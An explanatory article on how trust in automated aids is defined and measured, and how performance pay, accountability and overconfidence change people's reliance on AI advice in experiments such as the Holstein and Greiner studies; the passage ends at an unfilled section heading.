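# How Incentives and User Evaluation Affect Trust in Automated Systems

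## What is trust in an automated system, and why must a study put something at stake?

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of a task for them, such as an autopilot, an alarm or a program that recommends a decision. Researchers study it because people sometimes trust these machines too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Much of the evidence on trust comes from experiments, in which researchers have to give participants a reason to care whether the machine is right.

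That reason can vary a great deal. For example, a woman might use a program that estimates what houses will sell for. The program is an automated aid, a system that gives an alert, a recommendation or an answer that the user may accept or reject. In one online study she gets flat pay, a fixed sum for pricing thirty houses however well she does it, and she can finish fastest by copying the program's figures. In another she gets performance pay, an extra ten cents for each estimate close to the real price. Later she works for an estate agent, where a supervisor reviews her valuations and asks her to justify the odd ones. Eventually she uses the program to decide what to offer for a house she wants to buy.

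The program is equally accurate each time. A bad figure costs her nothing in the flat-pay study and ten cents in the bonus study. At the estate agent's, she loses some standing with her employer, and when she buys her own house, she may lose years of savings. If she tells a researcher after the flat-pay study that she trusts the program, her answer may not predict well what she will do as a buyer.

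### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust between people comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who studied trust within organisations and defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness rests on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control it. Lee and See adapted the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021), a survey of 83 papers, found that only 22 defined trust and that ten of those used Lee and See's definition.

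Both definitions include vulnerability, but they differ over what sort of mental state trust is. Mayer and his co-authors defined it as a willingness to act, while Lee and See defined it as an attitude that comes before any such willingness. Lee and See explained their choice with a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance, which means acting on the system's output, is the behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. People can also rely on a system without trusting it, as when the participant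 on flat pay copies figures she has no opinion about.

Most studies use a questionnaire to measure stated trust, which is how far people say they trust a system. Stated trust can differ from reliance both in the laboratory and outside it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) described a survey of more than 49,000 software developers, in which use of AI tools was rising while trust in their output fell. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported that 84% of respondents used or planned to use such tools, while 46% distrusted their accuracy and 33% trusted it. Using a tool they distrust can be rational for developers, because they can run the code and see whether it works.

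Social pressure can also separate trust from reliance. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. They doubted the accuracy of AI systems but used them heavily, and one explained, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". Someone may therefore rely more on the source they trust less, though eight people's accounts of their own habits cannot show how common this is.

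High trust is therefore a poor goal in itself. Researchers usually want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how dependable the system is. Lee and See added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If the house-price program got much worse and the user's trust barely changed, resolution would be poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or moments. For example, a user might trust the program on suburban terraces and doubt it on farmhouses.

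*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter condition. Trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's ability to do its job would change the trust. Suppose a user trusts a program because its screens look polished. The program may be excellent, since a company with money for good design often has money for good engineering, but the trust is still unwarranted because the user would keep trusting the program if its predictions got worse.

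The upper entries in the table concern the attitude, which is trust in the aid as a whole. The lower entries concern the behaviour, which is the decision to follow or reject one piece of advice.

| | The aid is dependable, or this advice is right | The aid is not dependable, or this advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts the aid, or follows the advice | Trust: well placed<br>Reliance: appropriate | Trust: too high<br>Reliance: overreliance |
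| The person distrusts the aid, or rejects the advice | Trust: too low<br>Reliance: underreliance | Distrust: well placed<br>Rejection: appropriate |

A person's trust in a system can be reasonable even when their reliance on it is not. If the house-price program is right about nine houses in ten, trusting it is reasonable, but following it on the one it gets wrong is still overreliance. Overreliance also includes following the program when the person's own judgement would have done better, and underreliance means rejecting it when following it would have done better. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without exercising any judgement. Under the definition they adopt, appropriate reliance requires the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect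 advice and to act on the difference.

### The argument that trust requires risk

Jacovi and his co-authors include vulnerability in their definition of trust, and they also argue that trust does not exist where the user runs no risk, so no study can measure it there. They reason that people trust in order to anticipate how someone or something will behave when the outcome could go against them. To be in that position, a person must perceive that some outcome would be bad for her and that it might happen but is not certain to. If she lacks either perception, she has no vulnerability to accept.

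Their example is a loan officer who uses an AI credit score. If the score is wrong, the applicant may default. The officer can trust the score only if she would mind a default and understands that the score could be wrong. Someone who labels the same applications for practice, when no loan will be made, has no default to worry about and so cannot trust the score in this sense.

They therefore argue that experiments asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. A participant who already knows the answer does not depend on the model, and its mistakes cannot hurt her. To see how much research this affects, they sorted the tasks in ERASER, a collection of datasets for testing whether language models' decisions can be explained, by how much effort each takes a person and how serious an error would be. Only two or three were both laborious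 and consequential. In one of these, the reader must work out from a scientific article whether a medical treatment had an effect. They used rough cut-offs and took text length as a proxy for effort, so the exercise works better as an illustration than as a measurement.

Vereschak and colleagues make a similar point with a medical example. A patient with a mild illness who takes a harmless treatment because the doctor recommends it shows confidence in the doctor. A patient with a serious illness who accepts a treatment despite its dangerous side effects shows trust. Twelve of the studies in their survey contained no element of vulnerability, so on this view those studies measured confidence but called it trust.

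One of the group later turned the argument into requirements for experiments. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, was writing about studies that test whether explaining a model's decisions changes people's trust in it. He sets four requirements:

1. Participants must do a task with a measurable outcome, so that there is such a thing as doing well or badly.
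2. They must face a risk and know about it. Misplaced trust or misplaced distrust has to have some cost.
3. They must be able to choose whether to rely on the machine. A study that only asks for opinions can skip this one, but then it captures stated trust alone.
4. The experimenter must vary how trustworthy the machine is, for instance by adding random errors to its answers, and measure trust at each level.

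The last requirement matters most. If an explanation raises trust in a model of unknown quality, researchers can't tell whether it helped or misled people, because a good explanation should lower trust in a bad model. Likewise, a bonus that increases reliance may have made people better judges of the aid or merely more compliant. Researchers can tell which only by comparing how people respond to good advice and to bad advice.

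Miller points to a design by Hussein and colleagues that comes close to meeting all four. Each participant worked with a more reliable and a less reliable agent, in varying order, and chose between relying on the agent and doing the task alone. Questionnaires at intervals recorded stated trust. Because the study had data on reliability, reliance and stated trust, the researchers could estimate how much of the effect of reliability on reliance passed through stated trust.

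Another approach, by Schmidt and Biessmann, reduces calibration to a single number. It uses the information transfer rate, which is how much one set of answers reveals about another, divided by the time the person took:

trust score = (information shared by the person's answers and the machine's, per unit of time) ÷ (information shared by the person's answers and the correct answers, per unit of time)

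A score of 1 means perfect calibration. A score above 1 means the person's answers follow the machine more closely than they follow the truth, which suggests too much trust, and a score below 1 suggests too little. Miller objects that the score measures agreement, and two parties can agree without either depending on the other. He proposes hiding the machine's answer and making the participant decide beforehand whether to hand the task over.

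### Do a few cents count?

Miller does not take the argument to rule out most experiments, even though most experimenters cannot put anyone's savings or health in danger. He accepts that missing a small bonus is nothing like undergoing invasive surgery, but argues that it is still a real risk. He cites one study in which performance bonuses raised people's output on both a creative and a simple task, and another in which small bonuses changed the decisions of anonymous online workers in economic games. If people change their behavior to earn a bonus, they evidently mind missing it.

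The definition from Jacovi and his co-authors supports Miller's case for small bonuses. It requires that the bad outcome be unwelcome and possible, but sets no minimum size. Ten cents is therefore enough if the participant wants the money and knows the aid can be wrong. The evidence about bonuses supports his case less strongly than it seems to, because it shows that small sums affect effort and choices, not that people feel exposed to a machine's mistakes. Miller also wants the bonus added to a guaranteed base payment, so the worst outcome for a participant is receiving only the sum she agreed to. He warns against treating trust measured at these stakes as evidence about high-stakes decisions.

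Some researchers reject the idea that a study of trust must put something at stake. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) adopts Lee and See's view of trust as an attitude and argues that, since an attitude is not a behaviour, researchers can study it by asking people about hypothetical situations. This argument has some merit, because a person can imagine buying a house and report honestly how she would feel about the program's estimate. But she is then predicting her own attitude under risk, and she may be wrong. Simulating the danger does not always help. Vereschak and colleagues mention a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated 1.5 out of 7 for credibility.

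A questionnaire without stakes arguably still measures what people expect of the system. Whether they would keep that expectation when they could lose something has to be tested, not settled by how we define trust. A small bonus lets researchers test this, but only at very low stakes.

### What moves people to care

Money is only one way to make an error matter. Psychologists divide motives into extrinsic and intrinsic. Extrinsic motivation is doing something "to attain some separable outcome", such as a payment, according to Ryan and Deci, quoted in Simply Psychology's *Extrinsic vs. Intrinsic Motivation*. Intrinsic motivation is doing something because you enjoy it. The same activity can have either motive. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) gives the example of reading a book, which one person does for a reward and another out of interest. People often have both motives at once, as when someone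 hurries to meet a colleague's deadline on a project they also like.

Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, argue that extrinsic motives also vary in how autonomous they are, meaning how far the person acts by her own choice. If the woman buying a house finds pricing tedious, her motivation is extrinsic, because she does it only to get the house. Yet that goal is entirely her own, which is hardly true for a stranger pricing houses for a ten-cent bonus. Wanting an answer for one's own purposes is different from enjoying the search for it, so a study that recruits enthusiasts does not necessarily reproduce the position of someone with a decision to make.

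Performance pay is the easiest motivator for experimenters to control. They can set the amount, pay it for each answer or as a prize for the best performer, and compare the result with flat pay.

Evaluation by other people affects users through concern for their reputation. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain or justify a decision to someone else, as the estate agent's trainee must. Image concern is worry about what others will think of one's ability or effort. Using the aid can itself cause this worry, so a trainee may hide that she consulted the program, even when its advice is good. Both accountability and image concern can change how much a person relies on the machine without changing what that person believes about it.

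Intrinsic motivation is harder to manipulate because an experimenter cannot give it to participants directly. A game can sometimes produce it, however. Miller recalls participants who asked to repeat an experiment unpaid to climb a leaderboard.

A real job combines all of these. The loan officer draws a salary and answers to a manager. She may take pride in judging applicants well, and her mistakes affect the applicants as well as her. She also works with the same aid for months, long enough to learn where it fails. Few experiments on appropriate reliance recruit people in her position. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people with experience of the subject or of AI.

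## How can payment change reliance without changing trust?

People can follow an automated aid more or less often without changing their opinion of it, because replacing its advice takes work that may not increase their pay. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, proposed a simple model of this choice for use in training AI systems to be better partners. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, used the model to explain overreliance and then tested experimentally whether a different pay scheme would reduce it.

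### When it pays to accept advice

In the model, a person receives one piece of advice. She can accept it, which costs her nothing, or solve the task alone, which takes effort. Her choice depends on five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the advice is right.
- P_H is the probability that she would be right if she solved the task alone.
- γ (gamma) is her reward for a correct decision.
- β (beta) is her penalty for a wrong one.
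- λ (lambda) is the cost of her effort, in the same units as the reward. It is the smallest sum for which she would do the extra work.

If she accepts, she gains γ when the advice is right and loses β when it is wrong, so on average she gets

P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI) β

If she solves the task alone, her own accuracy takes the place of the aid's, and she bears the cost of the effort whether or not she succeeds:

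P_H γ − (1 − P_H) β − λ

She accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Both contain −β, which cancels, and that leaves P_AI(γ + β) ≥ P_H(γ + β) − λ. Dividing by γ + β gives the threshold:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If judging for herself took no effort, a user would accept only advice at least as good as her own judgement. Because judging takes effort, she will also accept advice that she knows to be somewhat worse.

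Suppose someone earns 6p for each photograph she labels correctly, with no penalty for mistakes. Working alone, she gets 80% right and earns an average of 4.8p per photograph, but she counts the effort as a loss of 2p, which leaves 2.8p. Accepting an automated system's advice takes no effort, so it leaves her with the same amount if the advice is right about 47% of the time. She can therefore gain more by accepting advice that is wrong more often than right, even though she is more accurate working alone.

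If the reward doubles to 12p, working alone is worth 7.6p, and the advice has to be 63% likely to be right to match that. Keeping the reward at 6p and adding a 6p penalty for each wrong label would have the same effect, since only the sum of reward and penalty matters.

Her choices change even though her beliefs about the aid stay the same. If she thinks a piece of advice is 55% likely to be right, she accepts it at 6p and rejects it at 12p, and a questionnaire would record the same opinion both times. A researcher who saw only her choices might conclude that she trusted the aid less than before. In the extreme case of flat pay, reward and penalty are both zero, so solving alone gains her nothing and still costs 2p of effort. She therefore accepts all advice, however bad she thinks it is.

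Even an expert may accept a system's advice to save effort. In the main example that Bansal and colleagues use, a correct decision earns one unit, a wrong one loses one unit, and the effort of solving the task subtracts half a unit. A person who never makes a mistake would then accept any advice at least 75% likely to be right. If a wrong decision loses five units instead, the threshold rises to about 92%.

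Whether this counts as a fault depends on who needs the right answer. Bansal and colleagues treat effort as a loss to the person and the machine together, so accepting slightly worse advice can be the best policy for both. Holstein and colleagues call the same behaviour a misalignment of incentives, which is accurate only if a correct answer is worth more to somebody than the person earns for it. When the advice is 55% likely to be right, solving the task alone raises the chance of a correct label by 25 percentage points. At 6p a label, this is worth 1.5p, less than the 2p her effort costs her, so she is right to accept the advice if nobody values the label at more than 6p. If the label goes into a patient's medical record, she ought to solve the task herself, even though the pay doesn't make it worth her effort.

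### A bonus for solving alone

A higher reward for every correct answer narrows the gap between the threshold and the person's own accuracy, but it never closes it. Holstein and colleagues therefore add a bonus, θ (theta), which she earns only if she solves the task alone and gets it right. The threshold becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β)

She wins the bonus θ with probability P_H, so on average it is worth θP_H to her. When that equals the cost of her effort, λ, the fraction becomes zero and she accepts advice only if it is at least as good as her own judgement. The right bonus is therefore λ/P_H, which in the example is 2p divided by 0.8, or 2.5p. With that bonus, working alone earns her an average of 4.8p (80% of 8.5p, minus 2p). Accepting advice that is 80% likely to be right earns her the same average amount.

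Too large a bonus causes underreliance. At 5p, the worker would work alone even if she were certain the advice was right. To avoid this, an employer has to know how accurate she is and how much she minds the effort, and both vary from person to person and from task to task. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to observe.

### The experiment

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, from very low to very high. They could follow the label or move to a second screen without the label and choose a category themselves. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI did better than people on ten,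 worse on ten, and about equally well on ten.

Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. The baseline scheme paid for correct labels no matter how participants arrived at them. The static bonus paid extra for every photograph participants labelled correctly on their own. The dynamic bonus was larger but applied only to the 15 photographs on which the AI's confidence was below 50%.

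| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for any correct label | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for a correct label solved alone | None | 3p | 6p, if the AI's confidence was low |
| Photographs finished (average) | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Reliance (accepted the AI's label) | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve alone, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
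| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Pay strongly affected how often participants accepted the AI's label. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups, which all used the same AI and saw the same confidence ratings, so differences in prior opinion probably don't explain the effect. However, the researchers never asked participants how much they trusted the AI. A bonus for ignoring the AI may have led them to think its advice was poor, in which case pay changed trust as well as reliance.

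*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides somewhat closer evidence. In that study, stakes of ten cents an answer cut requests for AI advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, while confidence in answers barely changed among people with access to the AI (75.9 against 73.5 out of 100). But confidence in an answer is only a stand-in for trust in the AI.

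The experiment is also a loose test of the formula, because the researchers did not set the bonus at λ/P_H. They set the static bonus so that a person who solved everything alone would expect to earn as much as one who accepted everything. They assumed that solving a photograph takes 20 seconds, so that a person working alone would finish only 15 in the time allowed. Participants on the static bonus chose to solve nearly nine photographs in ten and still finished 27 of the 30, at about 11 seconds each, so the bonus overpaid them for the time they spent solving.

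The bonus schemes also halved the reward for following good advice, so the results show the effect of moving money from one kind of correct answer to another. They do not isolate the effect of adding a bonus to existing pay.

### Copying the answer to collect the bonus

Participants saw the AI's label before choosing whether to solve a photograph alone, so they could move to the second screen, pick the same label and collect the bonus. Under the static bonus, participants chose to solve the photograph alone and then picked the AI's label in 45% of responses, compared with 17% at baseline, where doing so earned nothing extra. Some admitted that they had done this for the money when they already agreed with the AI.

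The 45% is an upper limit on copying, because a person who works alone and gets the right answer will match the AI whenever the AI is also right. Subtracting the 17% at baseline would not reliably remove these honest matches, since people on the baseline scheme solved fewer photographs alone and probably chose different ones.

Even so, the recorded reliance of 13% understates how often people used the AI's answer. Adding the rates of accepted and matching labels gives a rough upper limit. If both rates are shares of all photographs, that limit is 68% at baseline, 58% under the static bonus and 52% under the dynamic bonus. By this measure, the static bonus reduced use of the AI's answers by about 10 percentage points, whereas recorded reliance fell by more than 37 points. If the matching rates are shares of the solved photographs only, the drop in the upper limit is about seven points.

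Judging by their accuracy, too, many participants probably copied the AI's advice even when they were recorded as not relying on it. Where the AI did better than people, recorded reliance fell from 73% at baseline to 30% under the static bonus, which Holstein and colleagues interpret as underreliance. But if participants had replaced good advice with their own guesses on photographs that people find hard, their accuracy should have dropped sharply, whereas it was slightly higher than at baseline.

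Hiding the label until participants had chosen, as Miller proposes, would have prevented this. It would also have changed the choice, since they would have had to decide without knowing the AI's answer.

### How strong is the evidence on accuracy?

Holstein and colleagues conclude that the static bonus made people less accurate and the dynamic bonus made them more accurate. Accuracy differed from baseline by about one percentage point in each case, yet they report t-values of −6.0 and 5.0. A t-value is a difference divided by its margin of uncertainty (standard error), and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is usually taken as a sign that chance is an unlikely explanation.

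These t-values are far too large for the size of the study. The researchers also report a Cohen's d (the difference divided by how much individuals vary) of about 0.1 for each bonus. With two groups of n people, t is roughly d × √(n/2), so 60 people per group and a d of 0.1 give a t of about 0.5. A t of 5 or 6 would require nearly 7,000 people in each group.

The weighting of participants probably explains the discrepancy. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to people whose scores they could estimate more precisely, using the formula n/(p(1 − p)), where n is the number of photographs a person finished and p is the person's score as a proportion. Someone who finished 25 photographs and got 64% right has a weight of about 109, and 60 such people have a combined weight of about 6,500. If the test uses that total as the number of participants, it gives t-values of about 5 and 6, almost exactly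 the published ones. The weighted t-test in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, uses the total weight this way. Holstein and colleagues do not name their software, so this explanation is a guess, but weighting participants does not increase the sample size beyond 60.

When recalculated with 60 people per group, the results on reliance are still statistically significant, with d-values of 1.6 and 1.3 giving t-values of about 9 and 7. The overall results on accuracy are no longer significant. For the dynamic bonus, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about three percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about five.

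The most promising result is that accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% under the dynamic bonus on photographs where people outperform the AI. A well-aimed bonus should help most on these photographs. However, the recalculated t-value is about 1.4, so the increase could easily be chance. A convincing test would need around 250 people per group.

Holstein and colleagues also argue that the dynamic bonus worked through its targeting, because accuracy rose significantly on photographs that carried a bonus and not on the others. But the two gains were nearly the same, at 1.3 percentage points on photographs with a bonus and 1.0 on the others. Reliance within the dynamic group did differ, at 10% on photographs with a bonus and 45% on those without. However, the bonus photographs were the ones the AI had marked as uncertain, and people would probably have accepted fewer of those labels anyway.

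### Paying for errors caught

The AI in this experiment was wrong about half of the photographs, so participants could avoid many mistakes by ignoring it. Performance pay has less effect when the aid is nearly always right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies a worker who starts from an AI's answer and decides how carefully to check it. Suppose a check takes effort that the worker values at 2p and always finds any error. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking improves the result one time in ten, so a correct answer must earn the worker 20p to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the reward must be £2. The paper proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to make checking worthwhile grows without limit as errors become rarer.

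Their remedy is for the employer to make the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct it, which they cannot earn by copying the AI. If one task in twenty has a planted error, a 40p bonus is worth an average of 2p per task checked. That covers the 2p cost of checking, however accurate the AI is on the remaining tasks.

The scheme works only if workers can't recognise the planted errors. These errors also make an AI that is wrong one time in a hundred appear to be wrong about six times in a hundred. A worker who notices the higher error rate may trust the AI less, and the employer would then be changing reliance through trust as well as pay.

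### What the model leaves out

Bansal and colleagues assume that the person in their model knows how accurate she and the aid are, and that she takes the aid's confidence score at face value. They warn that such complete trust could be dangerous in practice. Real users can misjudge both the aid and themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a paid fact-checking experiment in which participants gave AI predictions too little weight, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information. They judged the AI's reliability about right.

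Overconfidence counteracts the effect of effort. If the woman labelling photographs believes she is 90% accurate when she is really 80% accurate, her threshold at 6p rises from 47% to 57%, closer to where it should be. Adding the 2.5p bonus meant to correct for effort would raise it to 94%, and she would reject advice much more accurate than her own judgement. A bonus that corrects only for effort can therefore cause underreliance in people who overrate themselves.

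The model can include pride. If she values each correct label she works out herself at 2.5p more than one she copies, pride has the same effect on her choices as the bonus, without any extra pay.

Accounting for fear of blame requires a larger change to the model, which has a single penalty for any wrong decision, whoever made it. If she minds her supervisor's blame as much as losing 6p, her threshold falls from 47% to 27% when the supervisor blames her for mistakes she makes alone but excuses those she makes by following the aid. The threshold instead rises to 73% when the supervisor blames her only for following bad advice. Her opinion of the aid is again the same in both cases.

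The choice between accepting an answer and solving the problem also leaves out checking the answer, which many users do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who can work alone, accept an answer unchecked or verify it, and whose trust changes with experience. Users who verify an answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker and more flattering impression. When seeing others accept answers unchecked made that option more attractive to users, the simulation's measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51.

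Biswas's results come from a simulation that varied the cost of checking, not users' pay. But if people do learn in this way, pay that discourages checking would eventually affect trust too, because users would see fewer of the aid's mistakes. There is little time for this to happen in a five-minute experiment.

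## Do people follow automated advice more when they are paid for accuracy?

The effort-cost model predicts that performance pay makes people choosier about which advice they accept. But in two experiments from 1986 and 1990, people who had a good rule or aid to follow did worse when researchers rewarded accuracy. In a much larger experiment published in 2026, people relied more on an algorithm when they were paid for accuracy.

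### A good rule that paid people abandoned

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, asked participants to predict which of 20 students had won honours, based on the students' grades. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, told them its accuracy and warned them that it would be hard to beat. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, a review of 74 studies, report that participants with no money at stake mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while those paid ten cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. A third group competed for a prize of about $5 for the best score among 16 people. The review's summary table gives slightly different figures: 70% without pay, 64% with the ten cents and 66% with the prize.

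The review does not report how often each group followed the formula, but the scores allow a rough estimate. Each prediction had only two possible answers, so overriding the formula was right only when the formula was wrong. Overrides made at random would be right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for following the formula. On that assumption, a score of 66% corresponds to overriding the formula for two students in 20, and a score of 63% to overriding it for three or four. If participants had some skill at spotting the formula's mistakes, they must have overridden it more often than this to get the same scores. Overriding it would have raised their scores only if they were right more than half the time they did so.

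*Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (Ashton, 1990) found a similar pattern when people sorted company bonds into four rating categories. Participants saw three measures of each company's financial performance, and some also saw a decision aid's score. In the paid groups, the top two of 51 people each won a prize worth about $121 in 1997 dollars. The table shows the results as Camerer and Hogarth report them.

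| | No prize | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings without the aid (average) | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| Variance between people without the aid | 3.57 | 1.74 |
| Correct ratings with the aid (average) | 6.38 | 6.04 |
| Variance between people with the aid | 1.85 | 3.35 |

The aid raised the number of correct ratings by 1.74 among people with no prize to win, but by only 0.46 among people competing for one. The prize made scores less varied among people without the aid and more varied among people with it, as one would expect if some competitors stopped using the aid and others kept using it.

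The evidence that the prize did harm is weaker than the usual accounts of this experiment suggest. If each group had 51 people, the drop from 6.38 to 6.04 has a t-value of about 1.1, or less if the groups were smaller, so chance could easily have produced it. The difference between the prize's effects with and without the aid has a t-value of about 2.8, so it is safer to conclude that the prize helped people less when they had the aid.

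Camerer and Hogarth explain both results by misdirected effort. Paid participants try harder, which on tasks like these means adding their own judgement to a formula that does better without it. In the studies they reviewed where people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information, pay improved performance in two and worsened it in four. But they acknowledge that nobody measured effort directly in the honours experiment. They also expected findings that pay harms performance to be controversial, and suggested that researchers try to replicate them first.

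Overconfidence is the most likely reason people thought they could beat a formula after a warning that they probably couldn't. Misdirected effort does not explain it. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes another experiment from the 1986 paper, in which participants guessed which of three baseball players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. The researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. Participants who had done well on a baseball quiz used this rule less than those who had done badly, made more mistakes, and felt more confident.

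That comparison shows only a correlation, so Sieck and Arkes tried to change people's confidence. Their participants judged whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that judged 77% of them correctly. They seldom consulted it, and their own judgements were less accurate than the equation's. They remained overconfident even when told the right answers. In the last of three experiments, stronger feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy reduced their overconfidence, and participants then used the equation more and judged more accurately. This is good evidence that overconfidence makes people neglect an aid. But the researchers did not vary pay, so the claim that money makes overconfident people act on their confidence still rests on the older experiments.

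### A larger experiment with the opposite result

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked 1,489 people to estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna, each listed with a photograph, a description, review scores and a map. Participants received a fixed payment, a payment based on their own accuracy, or a tournament payment based on how they did against other participants. Within each payment type, one group worked without advice, another received advice from an algorithm trained on real Viennese listings, and a third received advice from an algorithm that the researchers described as also drawing on five people with experience of pricing such apartments.

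Participants with an algorithm made a first estimate, saw the advice and then gave a final estimate. This allowed the researchers to measure reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses €60, sees advice of €100 and settles on €80 has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

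Greiner and colleagues found that people relied more on the advice under both kinds of performance pay than under fixed pay. The table shows the change in the weight of advice. The standard errors are roughly 0.035 for the first apartment and 0.025 for the others.

| | First apartment | Apartments 2 to 5 | Apartments 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pay, AI algorithm | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
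| Tournament pay, AI algorithm | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Individual pay, algorithm with human expertise | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Tournament pay, algorithm with human expertise | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

Individual pay therefore moved people about a further tenth of the way towards the AI's figure. The effect was smaller when they believed that experts had contributed, and with tournament pay it was too small to distinguish from zero. Among people on fixed pay, mentioning the experts had raised reliance by 0.09 on the first apartment and by about 0.04 to 0.05 afterwards. Pay may have had less effect on people whom the description had already persuaded.

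Pay changed opinions of the algorithm less clearly than it changed behaviour. People on fixed pay rated the AI's credibility at about 6 out of 10. Ratings were 0.2 points higher under individual pay, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 0.4 points higher under tournament pay, a borderline result. Credibility is only one part of stated trust, but these ratings measure that trust more directly than the experiment with distorted photographs did.

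Participants usually gave the algorithm's advice less weight than they should have. When the researchers combined the advice with participants' first estimates to predict the true prices, the best combination put about 94% of the weight on the advice. Participants were therefore right to rely on it more, but doing so made little difference to their accuracy. For the last five apartments, having the advice reduced the average error by about 24 units of the listings' currency. Among people who had the advice, neither kind of performance pay changed the error by as much as one unit.

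The researchers suspected that differences between individuals were hiding a benefit of pay. When they recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in a group had given the advice the same weight, individual pay reduced the error by about 1.5, but tournament pay still had no reliable effect. According to an early abstract of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, pay improved performance both with and without the algorithm, but the published analysis does not support this for people who had the algorithm.

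The Vienna experiment's results on accuracy resemble those of the older experiments more than its results on reliance do. Tournament pay reduced errors on the second to fifth apartments among people who had no advice, but not among people who had the AI's advice. Ashton's prize similarly helped only people without the aid. Neither experiment clearly showed that pay improves decisions made with a good aid. The Vienna experiment cannot show whether pay makes people better at rejecting bad advice, because the quality of the algorithm did not vary.

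### Does the kind of contract matter?

A prize for the best performer can give people a reason to ignore good advice. Suppose 16 people use the honours formula, which gets exactly 14 of the 20 students right. If everyone follows it, they all tie, and each has about a 6% chance of the prize. If one of them overrides the formula on a single student chosen at random, her expected score falls by 0.4. But she has a 30% chance of picking a student the formula got wrong, which would give her a score of 15 and the prize outright. She can therefore improve her chance of the prize by departing from the advice, even if she is realistic about her own judgement.

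Camerer and Hogarth mention that tournaments should in theory encourage people to take risks, though they knew of little careful research on whether they do. The results give this idea mixed support. In the Vienna experiment, tournament pay raised reliance on the AI by 0.10 less than individual pay did on the first apartment, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Later the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. In the honours experiment, the theory implies that the prize should have done more harm than paying ten cents a prediction, but the review's table shows that it did slightly less.

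The type of payment cannot explain why the old and new results are opposite. Arkes and colleagues used both a payment for each prediction and a prize, and both were associated with lower accuracy. In the Vienna study, both kinds of pay increased reliance on the AI.

### Why do the results differ?

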